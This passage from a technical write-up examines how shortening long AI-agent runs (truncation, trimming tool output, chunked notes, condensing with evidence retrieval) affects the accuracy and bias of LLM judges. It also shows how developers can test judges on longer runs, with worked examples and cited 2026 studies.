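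A larger window does not help with runs of a million tokens, and reading a whole run costs more. Judges can also be less accurate on long runs that fit in the window. Developers therefore still shorten runs, and each method removes different evidence.

### Cutting the start, the middle or the end

With room for 30 whole steps, the three obvious cuts of the invented run are these:

| Steps kept | Includes an error at step 14? | Includes an error at step 30? | Includes the final failure? |
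|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 (cut the end) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last 30 (cut the start) | No | No | Yes |
| First 15 and last 15 (cut the middle) | Yes | No | Yes |

Cutting the middle works for this run because it keeps step 14, where the agent misread the file. If the agent had made the same mistake at step 30, the cut would remove it, and the judge would receive a sensible beginning and a failed ending with nothing to connect them. Cutting the end keeps both possible errors but removes the failed tests that would show why the reading at step 14 was wrong.

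No single way of truncating a run is safe for every task. Keeping only the second half would have removed the decisive step from most of the coding runs that Shen and colleagues charted, where it tended to come early. The same cut would usually have kept the reference step in the airline runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, since that step tended to be near the end.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, wanted to predict during a coding run whether it would fail, so that they could stop it early. Their predictor receives only the last three steps, which is an extreme version of cutting the start. Their program first shortens the agent's text in each step to 700 characters and the step's result to 900. If the input still exceeds 1,600 tokens, the program removes text from the middle and marks the gap.

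Liang and colleagues gave the same windows to six general-purpose models, whose AUC was between 0.60 and 0.75. AUC here is roughly the chance that a judge rates a failing run as riskier than a succeeding one that has cost a similar amount, so 0.5 is guessing. The last three steps therefore contain some information about how a run will end, but predicting the outcome is much easier than identifying which earlier step caused a failure. The paper doesn't report results for longer windows, so the loss from cutting is unknown.

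Two details of their program are worth copying for any judge. The prompt includes the number of steps the agent has taken, which shows that there were others even when the judge receives only three. The program also rejects input that is still too long instead of cutting it again without warning. Without such a check, a developer may never learn that part of a run was cut.

Judges sometimes do better when they see less of the run. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of judges that watch for agents breaking rules, one judge scored 0.59 for timely detection when it saw the five preceding steps and 0.55 when it saw all of them. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), by contrast, the stronger judges matched a human's choice of when to intervene only when they saw the whole run so far, not just the last three thoughts. But that test used a single run of 56 actions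 and one person's labels, and some earlier results did not replicate.

### Shortening each tool result

A less drastic approach is to keep every step and shorten the tool output. In the invented run, dividing 120,000 tokens among 60 steps leaves 2,000 per step. If the agent wrote 300 of the 4,000 tokens in each step, the developer can keep all of the agent's text and cut the tool output from 3,700 tokens to 1,700.

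*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a program that divides the judge's context window unevenly among the steps of a run. It first labels each step "ok", "warning" or "error" by matching patterns in the tool's output. A language model writes the rules for this matching in advance from earlier runs, and applying them needs no further model calls. The program then rewrites structured output in a more compact format and replaces repeated text with a reference to its first appearance.

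If the run is still too long, the program sets a limit $c_i$ on the output of each step $i$. With $\ell_i$ as the length after compaction and $\tau_i$ as the step's label, the limits satisfy

$$\min(\ell_i, M_{\tau_i}) \le c_i \le \ell_i, \qquad \sum_i c_i \le B, \qquad M_{\text{ok}} < M_{\text{warning}} < M_{\text{error}}$$

$B$ is the space available for outputs, and $M$ is the minimum that a step with a given label keeps. The program shortens the longest "ok" outputs first, and shortens warnings and errors only once every "ok" output is at its minimum. Suppose two "ok" outputs have 20,000 and 8,000 characters, an "error" output has 6,000, and $B$ is 18,000. The program cuts the longest output to 8,000, then both "ok" outputs to 6,000, and leaves the "error" output unchanged. If the minimums add up to more than $B$, it cuts the text off at the limit.

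The program shortens a single output without using a language model. It selects passages that resemble the task and the step's input, and avoids passages that repeat what it has already selected.

This scheme could work badly for the misread file. Reading the file succeeded, so the rules would probably label step 14 "ok". Suppose ten later steps contain failed tests and keep their full 3,700 tokens. Tool output has a total of 120,000 − 60 × 300 = 102,000 tokens, so the other 50 steps share 65,000, or 1,300 each. The judge would get every failed test in full but only about a third of the file that the agent misread. The lines that contradict the agent's reading might be cut, especially if their importance became clear only later. In failed runs, errors tend to be concentrated in late steps, so the scheme can also give the judge more detail about late steps than early ones.

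The rules also miss many failures. When Phan and colleagues used the labels without a judge, they flagged a problem in only 25 of 44 failed runs by a general-purpose team of agents and 9 of 29 failed customer-service runs. The remaining runs had no steps labeled as warnings or errors, so the extra protection for those steps had no effect.

With a judge, the results were much better. Phan and colleagues limited each run to 50,000 characters and compared GPT-5-mini's answers with human annotations of where the run went wrong. The baseline was AgentRx, a method that makes several calls to the same model:

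| | LiteTrajEval | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose runs: annotated failures located within three steps | 83.1% | 45.4% |
| Customer-service runs: annotated failures located within three steps | 82.1% | 59.2% |
| Cost for all 73 runs | $0.42 | $2.46 |

The percentages cover only runs in which the method reported a problem. The measure also doesn't penalise a judge for naming extra steps. In the one example Phan and colleagues print, LiteTrajEval lists steps 31, 33 and 35 for a single annotated failure at step 33.

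These figures show that a cheap judge with a fixed budget can be useful, but they don't measure the effect of shortening, because Phan and colleagues did not give the same judge the uncut runs or remove parts of the method one at a time. The customer-service runs averaged 35,870 characters, so many of them fitted without shortening. The general-purpose runs averaged 82,607 characters, and the longest, at 360,899, had to be cut by at least 86%.

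Real runs may be easier to compact than the invented one. Phan and colleagues also deployed the method on an agent that diagnoses faults on a cloud platform. Most of the reduction came from compacting the very large outputs of a few calls, such as log queries. When a few huge outputs fill most of a run, a developer can shorten them heavily and leave the rest nearly whole.

### Judging in chunks with carried notes

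The judge can also read the whole run over several calls, each covering one chunk and ending with notes for the next. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (Ye, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes STITCH, a system that uses this approach to select parts of coding runs as training data.

The first stage chooses where to split. A split is safe after a tool's reply or when a new user instruction arrives, and unsafe between a call and its reply. If $C_k$ is the set of safe points at least $L_{\min}$ steps after the previous split $t_{k-1}$, the next split is

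$$t_k = \min\left(C_k \cup \{t_{k-1} + L_{\max}\}\right)$$

The program takes the first safe point after the minimum length. If there is none before the maximum length, it splits there anyway.

The judge then reads each chunk $B_k$ with the notes $m_{k-1}$ from the chunk before, and produces scored segments $S_k$ and new notes:

$$(S_k, m_k) = f(B_k, m_{k-1})$$

Each segment is a subtask with a summary and a score from 1 to 10. A final call reads all the summaries and scores and evaluates the whole run.

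The invented run would split into three chunks of 20 steps and 80,000 tokens each, with step 14 in the first. If the judge accepts the agent's reading of the file, it might write in its notes that the agent has found the source of the bug. In the second and third calls, the judge would then start from the agent's mistake as an established fact, without the file to check it against. The failed tests in the third chunk might make the judge doubt this, but the published method has no stage for revising the first chunk's score, and the final call produces only an overall evaluation.

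Chunking also changes how much hindsight the judge has for each step. With 20-step chunks, the judge sees 19 later steps when it scores step 1, none when it scores step 20, and 19 again when it scores step 21. Scores could therefore drift within each chunk and jump at each boundary. A step's score should not depend on whether it comes last in its chunk, so a tester can check for this pattern by moving the boundaries ten steps and scoring the run again.

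Seeing even one later step can change the judge's score for an action. In the mug example from Liu and colleagues, the score for opening the microwave rose from 0.18 to 0.66 once the judge could also read the next action, heating the mug, and its result. Showing the judge the whole run produced a rise only partly larger than this one. A chunk boundary between the two actions would have prevented the rise from 0.18 to 0.66.

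Ye and colleagues tested only the agents they trained on the selected data. A 30-billion-parameter coding model solved 43.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks after this training, compared with 34.4% after training on data selected by a more standard method. The gain may come from a statistical filter in their pipeline, which discards weak runs before the judge reads them. They did not check the judge's scores against human labels or compare versions with and without the notes.

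The closest measurement of what notes lose comes from Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*. The task was answering questions about agent runs, which is easier to mark than judging steps. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, they knew exactly which turns contained the evidence for each answer. A model that received those turns in full answered 46% of the questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the turns with the notes that four memory systems had made from them, and finally had each system find the relevant notes by itself:

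| Memory system | Original turns | Notes on those turns | System finds the notes itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| AMem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

The drop from the first column to the second comes from note-taking alone, since the model still received notes on exactly the right turns. Zhao and colleagues think these systems lose so much because their designers built them for conversation, which has a lot of filler. An agent's record is denser, and a summary can easily drop the exact state or value that a later question depends on. A judge's notes could lose evidence in the same way, although notes written for a judge might keep more of that evidence.

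### Condensing the run and fetching evidence on demand

If the notes stay linked to the original steps, a judge can go back and check. SeekJudge works this way for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, where most of the record consists of screenshots. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, divide the work among four roles, which a single model can fill:

1. The Condense role compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines.
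2. The Ground role works out what the agent clicked on, since the raw record may give only coordinates.
3. The Seek role reads the resulting text timeline of the whole run. If it needs a detail, it picks a screenshot and writes a question about it.
4. The Analyze role answers that question from that one screenshot and returns the answer as text.

Seek and Analyze repeat this for up to eight rounds, and Seek then scores the run and classifies every step. No call has to hold more than two screenshots. For a run with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest call takes about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for the earlier judge OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge, another earlier judge. By extrapolation, CUAJudge would fill a 128,000-token window at about 90 images and SeekJudge at about 700.

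In the invented run, notes of 150 tokens per step would total 9,000 tokens. If the judge flagged step 14, it could send the original file and a question to a separate call, which would have the full file, unlike in the other methods. But the judge has to flag the step first. If the note on step 14 records that the agent opened a file and found the bug there, nothing indicates a problem until the failed tests suggest that the diagnosis was wrong. Seek's timeline covers the whole run, so at least that later evidence is available when Seek chooses what to fetch.

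Wan and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested each version on 278 runs with human labels for every step. Their measure, F1, combines how many of the judge's positive verdicts are right with how many of the true cases it finds:

| Version | F1, whole run | F1, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| No fetching | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| No fetching, no notes on what was clicked | 72.3 | 40.1 |
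| No fetching, no notes on what changed | 67.1 | 34.3 |

Fetching added 7.0 points for wrong steps but only 2.3 for whole runs. This makes sense, because a summary may be enough to tell that a run failed, while deciding whether one click was wrong often depends on a detail on the screen. Even the full method is a weak judge of steps. The runs averaged only about 20 steps, and none of these versions reads all the original screenshots in one call, so the table doesn't show how much condensing hurts the judge's performance.

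A separate experiment suggests one reason why condensing a run might improve a judge's verdicts. Wan and colleagues selected 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and always gave that screenshot to CUAJudge, running on an 8-billion-parameter model. As they added other screenshots from the same run, F1 fell from 68 to 61, and the judge wrongly accepted more failed runs. Adding the same number of tokens in meaningless images did not lower F1, so for this judge the drop came from the content of the extra screenshots rather than the added length.

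Zhao and colleagues found something similar with text. On runs from six kinds of agent, Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of questions correctly when working from the run itself. With the same model, the existing memory systems they tested scored at most 46.1%. Their own system, AMA-Agent, reached 57.2%. It records states and the links between them, and can run keyword searches when the first notes it retrieves are not enough. Without the searches and other retrieval tools, its accuracy fell to 44%.

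For assigning credit to steps, the evidence therefore leans towards keeping some record of every step and letting the judge retrieve the originals. This evidence is thin because the best ablation concerns screenshots and the comparison with unshortened runs concerns question answering. If a few large tool outputs account for most of the excess length, shortening only those outputs is simpler and may be enough.

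### How truncation can pass for a position effect

Truncation removes evidence according to its place in the run, so its effects often line up with position. They can arise in two ways.

**Default scores.** A program that expects 60 scores has to put something in for the steps the judge never received. Suppose the developer keeps the last 30 steps of the invented run and the judge scores all of those correctly. Take reference scores that rate each step on its own merits: +1 for steps 1 to 13, −1 for step 14 and an average of +0.5 for the rest. The first half then has an average reference score of (13 − 1 + 16 × 0.5) / 30 = +0.67. The signed bias depends on the default:

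| Default for missing steps | Bias, first half | Bias, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ("no opinion") | −0.67 | 0 |
| +1 ("no error found") | +0.33 | 0 |

When early steps don't fit in the judge's context window and receive a default score, the judge appears too strict with those steps if the default is low and too lenient if it is high. The programmer's choice of default produces this entire pattern, without any mistake by the judge. The same problem arises when a rubric's criteria cite only some steps and the others need a default score.

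The judge may receive a step without the earlier steps that justify it. If the agent uses a file path at step 50 that it found at step 8, a judge that has only the last 30 steps may conclude that the agent made the path up. Late steps that depend on early ones would then score too low. GPT-5-mini was similarly stricter on mathematics when its prompt lacked the earlier steps.

Lost evidence can also make a judge too lenient. Suppose the judge scores each step in a separate call that includes only the most recent 30 steps, and is instructed to carry errors forward. When it scores step 43, it receives steps 14 to 43 and can trace the pointless edits back to the misread file. When it scores step 44, it receives steps 15 to 44, which no longer include the mistake, and the remaining work looks competent. If the judge's average score for these steps goes from −1 to +0.5, it would appear to become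 much more lenient at step 44 in a plot of score by position, although it applied the same standard throughout.

A developer can separate these effects from a true position effect by changing how much text the judge receives. If the developer keeps 20 recent steps instead of 30, the jump in this example moves from step 44 to step 34. Similarly, if the developer keeps the last 20 steps of the run, the boundary between default and real scores moves from step 30 to step 40. A preference for early or late steps should not move with the cut. A shorter prompt can also change the judge's accuracy, but a sharp jump that follows the boundary is strong evidence of truncation.

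### Telling a blind judge from a mistaken one

A judge may miss an error because the error was not in its input or because it read the error and misjudged it. Fixing the first problem requires a different way of shortening runs, and fixing the second requires a better judge or prompt.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, builds test runs that separate the two. In a simulated support desk, a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly in six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program then makes one change, such as skipping the eligibility check, and replays the run. Each of the 300 faulty runs therefore has a matching correct run, and a label records whether the fault changes the text that a given judge receives.

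One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so this judge could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of these types. Recall, the usual measure, counts all of these flags as detections. But the judge flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often, because it treated the replies in certain kinds of case as signs of a fault, such as full-price refunds, where it flagged 13 of 17 correct runs.

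Mohammadi's alternative measure is *paired discrimination*. If $\hat{y}$ is 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 when it doesn't, and $\tau_0$ is the correct twin of $\tau$, it is the average over faulty runs of

$$\hat{y}(\tau) - \hat{y}(\tau_0)$$

For faults that don't reach the judge's input, paired discrimination is zero on average however good the judge is, because the two inputs are identical. It was also more stable than recall in a repeat of the experiment on a newer version of the software that ran the model. The same judge's recall on these faults fell to between 20% and 26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero.

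The repeat also varied the judge's view and its instructions separately. For the four types of fault that don't affect the reply, paired discrimination was:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Received only the reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Received every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

A judge could not detect these faults without the relevant steps, whatever its instructions. When the steps were available, the instruction accounted for the remaining 0.31.

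In another type of fault, the program added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge that checked every step often judged these sentences wrongly even though they were in its input, so giving it more of the run would not help. Its paired discrimination was only +0.18. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, its explanation mentioned the false sentence and accepted it.

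The same labels work for shortened runs. A tester inserts a fault at steps 6, 18, 30, 42 and 54 of a correct 60-step run, making one faulty version per step. The tester then shortens each faulty version and the correct run in the same way and checks whether the shortened texts differ. If only the last 30 steps are kept, only the faults at steps 42 and 54 reach the judge. A judge that catches every fault it receives and never flags the correct run would have a paired discrimination of 2/5 = 0.4 overall. Its score would be 0 for faults in the first half and 1 for faults in the second, which would look like a severe position effect. Counting only the faults that reached the judge gives 1.0, so the tester knows to change how the run is shortened rather than change the judge.

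Methods that write notes need a slightly different check. A language model may word its notes differently each time, so two sets of notes can differ even if neither mentions the fault. The tester has to check whether the notes mention the fault and, with a method like SeekJudge, record whether the judge fetched the original step.

Mohammadi's runs are also simpler than real ones because the scripted agent carries on after a mistake as if nothing had happened, whereas a real agent's mistake affects what it does next. In the invented run, the last 30 steps don't include the misread file but are full of the consequences of misreading it. This case, in which the judge sees the consequences but not the mistake, deserves a separate label. The judge may correctly conclude that the run went wrong earlier, but it can only guess where.

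### Scoring the same runs whole and shortened

Inserted faults show what the judge can detect. To find out how much shortening changes ordinary scores, the tester can use runs that fit in the window and score them both ways:

1. Choose runs that fit whole, such as 30-step runs of 120,000 tokens.
2. Shorten each one with the method intended for long runs, and by the same proportion. The 60-step run has to shrink by half, so these would shrink to 60,000 tokens.
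3. Score every step in both versions with the same model, prompt and rubric. Score the whole version twice, to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
4. For each step, record whether the judge received it in full, in shortened form, only as a note or not at all. Record missing scores as missing, before any default replaces them.
5. Average the change in score for each fifth of the run, and separately for each of those four kinds of step.

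For a set of steps $P$, the truncation effect is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P}\left(s_t^{\text{short}} - s_t^{\text{whole}}\right) = b_{\text{short}}(P) - b_{\text{whole}}(P)$$

The reference scores cancel out, so the tester can measure the effect without human labels. This average excludes steps that have no score in the shortened version, and the tester should report the number of those steps separately. The average absolute change is also useful, because increases and decreases can cancel in the signed average.

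The log from step 4 helps explain any pattern. If scores change only where the judge received a shortened tool result, the method is probably removing something important from those results. If scores also change for steps that the judge received in full, those steps may depend on evidence removed elsewhere. Changes no larger than the difference between the two whole-run scorings are probably noise.

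The tester still needs human labels to decide which version is better, because the baseline whole-run score can itself be wrong, as the experiment with extra screenshots showed. To save effort, people can label only the steps whose scores changed most and a random sample of the others.

Runs short enough to fit in the judge's window may fail in different ways from longer runs. A tester can get closer to the real case by using a judge with a large window. For example, the tester can give all 60 steps to a model with a 256,000-token window, then limit the model to 128,000 tokens and score the run again. Both scores must come from the same model.

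Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, show what happens otherwise. They had a judge summarise each run and used the summary to help train an agent. One judge, Kimi-K2.6, had a window of 256,000 tokens and the other, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 32,000. The trained agents succeeded at these rates on WebShop, where the web pages are long, and on ALFWorld:

| Judge | WebShop | ALFWorld |
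|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.2% | 76.4% |
| Difference (points) | 8.9 | 10.3 |

Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen did worse than Kimi-K2.6 on WebShop because Qwen's context window cut off important evidence. Truncation may have contributed, but we can't tell from this comparison. The gap is slightly larger on ALFWorld, where they say the observations are short, and Kimi-K2.6 is a much stronger model, which could explain both gaps.

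Few studies directly measure how shortening a run changes a judge's step scores. The closest result for agents comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that action rankings shifted between the prefix view and the whole run, but their runs were short and the prefix view left out only later steps. No published test appears to have the same judge score long agent runs both whole and shortened and report how the scores change by position, so developers have to run that test on their own data.

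For now, the safest way to handle a step that the judge never received is to leave its score blank. A zero or a +1 in the same column as real scores would be indistinguishable from a judgement to anyone who later averages the scores or trains on them.

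## Testing the judge on longer runs than it was tuned on

A judge can receive every step of a run and still score it badly because the run is longer than those used to tune the judge. Even a developer who only prompts a judge tunes it, by checking the wording, the rubric and any score threshold against labelled runs. Labelling long runs takes a lot of work. For Zhang and colleagues' *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts spent 84 hours marking one decisive error in each of 184 failed runs. Zhang and colleagues left out most of one task set for the system with the longest runs because its logs were too complex to annotate.

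Suppose a developer tuned the judge on runs of about 20 steps, then used it on the invented 60-step run. Its accuracy may fall on the longer run, its signed bias may grow, or both may happen. Most published tests measure only accuracy.

### Finding the decisive error in longer runs

Zhang and colleagues' Who&When logs come in two groups. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, none of which has more than 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have a median of 32 steps and a maximum of 130.

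In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. They divided the Magentic-One runs into five bands by length. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer, and in the longest band, 93 to 130 steps, it was close to 0% for all three methods.

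That result is weaker than it looks because the 58 runs are split into five bands, which average fewer than 12 runs each. A method with 10% accuracy would get all 12 runs in a band wrong about 28% of the time. The experts' labels may also be less reliable on long logs, which would lower any judge's measured accuracy.

Newer models do much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated the first two methods with Opus 5. They also tested their own method, in which a model first builds a graph of how each step used earlier ones and then consults the log as needed. None of the judges in this table had the correct answer to the task:

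| Judge | Runs of up to 10 steps | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Opus 5, step by step | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5, with the graph | 55.2% | 29.3% |

All three Opus 5 methods are still far less accurate on the second group. But different systems produced the two groups, so they differ in more than length.

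*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison. Its method, DeFA, splits a long run into segments. The model examines each segment in full alongside summaries of all the others, so it has some hindsight even for early steps. It records which steps used which earlier content, lists the suspicious steps, and traces where each one's information came from and what it affected. A final call compares the candidates and picks one. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. DeFA picked step 16, as the human annotators had.

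With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. All the runs with more than 10 steps come from Magentic-One, so a difference between agent systems can't explain the drop, but the longer runs may involve harder tasks.

### Correcting for chance

Part of the drop comes from arithmetic. A judge that picks one step at random from a run of $T$ steps is right with probability $1/T$, so the same skill gives a lower score on a longer run. One way to correct for this is to divide the accuracy by the average chance of a correct guess:

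$$\text{multiple of chance} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $T_i$ is the length of run $i$. The formula averages $1/T_i$, which gives a different answer from dividing 1 by the average length. The Magentic-One runs average 51.6 steps, and 1/51.6 is 1.9%, but a random guess is right 4.2% of the time because it is much more likely to be right on short runs.

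Deng and colleagues don't give the number of runs in each band. Their percentages fit 11 correct out of 24 and 5 out of 29, which would mean that DeFA was right on about 62% of the remaining 131 runs. If run lengths are spread evenly within each of the two longer bands, the correction gives:

| Run length | Exact step found | Random guess | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 steps | about 62% | at least 10% | at most 6 |
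| 11 to 32 steps | 45.8% | about 5% | about 9 |
| 33 to 130 steps | 17.2% | about 1.4% | about 12 |

The multiple doesn't fall with length and may rise. But the last accuracy is based on only 5 correct out of 29. Its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 34%, so the multiple could be between about 5 and 24.

A judge that is right 17.2% of the time does as well as someone guessing among about six candidates. Narrowing a run of 70 steps to six candidates takes at least as much skill as narrowing a run of 20 steps to two, which is roughly what DeFA did in the middle band. The multiple of chance reflects this skill, but a developer who wants to penalise the decisive step needs the raw accuracy, because on the longest runs about five of every six penalties would fall on the wrong step.

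Tests that accept a near miss need the same correction. Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, when given the whole Magentic-One log, came within five steps of the decisive error 43.1% of the time. That range covers up to 11 steps, so a random guess could succeed in as many as 11 × 4.16% = 46% of these runs. The true figure is somewhat lower, since the range often extends past the start of the run. Even so, the 43.1% is little evidence that GPT-4o could find the right part of the run.

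### Why the first error is harder to find than the others

A judge also has more chances to make a mistake on a longer run. If it labels each step correctly with probability $p$ and its mistakes are independent, it labels every step of a $T$-step run correctly with probability $p^T$. A judge that is right on 98% of steps would therefore label 67% of 20-step runs without a mistake but only 13% of 100-step runs, even though 2% of its labels are wrong at both lengths. Real mistakes tend to cluster by task, which makes this decline slower.

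The same arithmetic affects any search for the first error. To find a first error at step $k$, the judge must accept every step before it and reject step $k$, which has probability $p^k$. If the judge's accuracy per step stays at $p = 0.95$, it finds a first error at step 4 in 81% of runs and one at step 8 in 66%.

In *AgentProcessBench*, whose human labels carry errors forward, Fan and colleagues report both measures separately for the longest quarter of the runs in each task set. Depending on the judge, accuracy per step was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on these runs, and accuracy on the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. The arithmetic alone could lower first-error accuracy by 15 points, but it can't explain the drop in accuracy per step. Either the judges got worse at individual steps, or the steps were harder to judge.

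Gemini-3-Flash-Preview was an exception. With reasoning off, it lost a lot of accuracy on the longest runs, but it stayed fairly stable with reasoning on.

These runs are long only compared with the rest of the set. According to the published length statistics, the longest quarter starts at roughly 15 steps for customer service and somewhere between four and seven for HotpotQA. A judge that loses 10 points at that length could lose much more at 60 steps, but we can't tell from these data.

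### The reported collapse above 32,000 tokens

Wang and colleagues report a larger decline on Plan-RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two tool-using runs. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many pairs this result is based on. Their longest input with a single run has 29,622 tokens, so an input can exceed 32,000 only when it contains both runs of a pair. The maximum lengths they report make this possible in only three of the seven groups of pairs, and the average run in those groups has between about 4,300 and 6,600 tokens, so probably few pairs exceed the threshold. If there were ten, a judge that guessed would get three or fewer right 17% of the time.

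Their results by number of turns don't show a collapse among language-model judges:

| Turns | Language-model judges | Reward models that return one number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The language-model judges were more accurate on runs of 31 or more turns than on runs of one to five. The accuracy of the reward models, which score each run separately, fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The mix of tasks also differs between rows. Many of the shortest runs come from the tasks with irrelevant or unavailable tools, on which most judges did poorly.

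The collapse is therefore a good reason to test a judge on long inputs, but 32,000 tokens is not an established limit. Half of the invented run is 120,000 tokens, almost four times that length.

### When bias grows with length

None of the results so far shows whether judges become too strict or too lenient on long runs. Two judges can lose the same amount of accuracy and have very different biases. In this invented example, half the steps are sound, and a judge passes or fails each one:

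| | Sound steps failed | Flawed steps passed | Accuracy | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Long runs, judge A | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Long runs, judge B | 0% | 40% | 80% | +20 |

Judge A has become noisier, while judge B has become lenient. Averaging over more runs helps only with judge A.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) has some of the only direct evidence of growing bias in agent runs. It uses a rubric to predict whether an unfinished coding run will succeed. To test the predictions, it scores one run for each of 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, judging the run so far after every ten steps up to step 100. It treats each score as a predicted probability of success and compares it with the final result.

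Both the scores and the prediction error rose as the runs got longer. If the scores had risen because the runs were going well, the error should have shrunk as the judge saw more of each run. The paper calls this a strong length bias and concludes that the scores can rank runs at the same step but can't serve as a general process reward, which has to be comparable across steps within a run. The bias may arise because a rubric gives credit for things an agent has done at least once, such as opening the right file, and the agent has time to do more of them in a longer run.

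This is the opposite of the drift in mathematics, where GPT-5-mini became stricter towards the end of a solution. The two judges answered different questions, so the results don't conflict, but a developer can't assume either direction for a new judge.

This check is cheap because it needs no step labels. For a judge that predicts success, the signed bias at step $t$ is

$$b(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\left(s_{i,t} - R_i\right)$$

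where $N_t$ is the number of runs still under way at step $t$, $s_{i,t}$ is the predicted probability for run $i$, and $R_i$ is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose 200 runs are still going at step 60 and 30% of them eventually succeed. The average prediction at that point should be about 0.30. If it is 0.55, the judge is too optimistic by 0.25. The test works only with the prefix view, since a judge that reads the ending already knows the answer. It also can't check a judge that scores whether each step was correct or helpful.

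### More steps, more tokens or denser tool output

Longer runs usually have more steps and more tokens, and the evidence about any one step may be more spread out. Knowing which of these makes the judge less accurate helps a developer choose a remedy. For example, shortening tool results helps if the cause is the number of tokens, but does little if it is the number of steps.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, separated some of these factors. As in *AMA-Bench*, the task was answering questions about the record of an agent's run. The agent had to identify a hidden item by calling search tools and making guesses, and after each wrong guess the environment told it which attributes matched. In one format, the tools returned only the items that met every condition, so it took hundreds of turns to fill the context. In the other, they returned a full list for each condition,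 which filled the same space in far fewer turns. GPT-4.1, reading records of 128,000 tokens, answered this share of questions correctly:

| Question about | Many turns, short tool results | Few turns, long tool results |
|---|---|---|
| The environment's feedback | 47.3% | 68.2% |
| The tools' output | 36.0% | 25.3% |

Total length was the same throughout. For questions about the feedback, spreading the record over many turns lowered the score by 21 points. The tool output was irrelevant to those questions, and GPT-4.1 apparently skipped a few large blocks more easily than it followed hundreds of small updates. For questions about the tools' output, packing the results into dense blocks lowered the score by 11 points.

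Fang and colleagues explain both effects with one measure, the number of tokens a model has to go through to collect the evidence for an answer. It averaged 536 tokens for the easiest of the four combinations, then 2,044, 3,041 and 11,440 for the others, and accuracy fell with each increase. Four averages from one model are too few to establish a rule, and the questions also differed. But the measure is more useful than total length for thinking about a judge. In the invented run, if a failed test at step 20 contradicts the agent's reading of the file at step 14, the two pieces of evidence are about 24,000 tokens apart. If the first such test comes at step 50, they are about 144,000 tokens apart, and the judge has to connect them across most of its context window.

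Total length mattered as well. In the format with many turns, average scores for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell considerably beyond 256,000 tokens. At one million tokens, GPT-4.1 scored below 30 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. These are older models. The longer records also had more turns, so these results don't isolate the effect of token count.

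Familiar content can hide the problem. When the hidden items were Pokémon, GPT-4.1 identified the target from the shorter records 30% to 40% of the time. When codes replaced the names and attributes, almost every model scored close to zero. Fang and colleagues think the models had been relying on what they already knew about Pokémon. A judge tested on long runs in a well-known software project could also benefit from prior knowledge, and then do worse on a company's private code.

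To separate the factors for a judge, a tester can make several versions of the same run and keep the steps to be scored identical:

- 30 steps of 4,000 tokens, which is 120,000 tokens in total
- 60 steps of 2,000 tokens, also 120,000 in total, with 30 harmless steps added and irrelevant tool output removed
- 60 steps of 4,000 tokens, or 240,000 in total, with the irrelevant tool output left in

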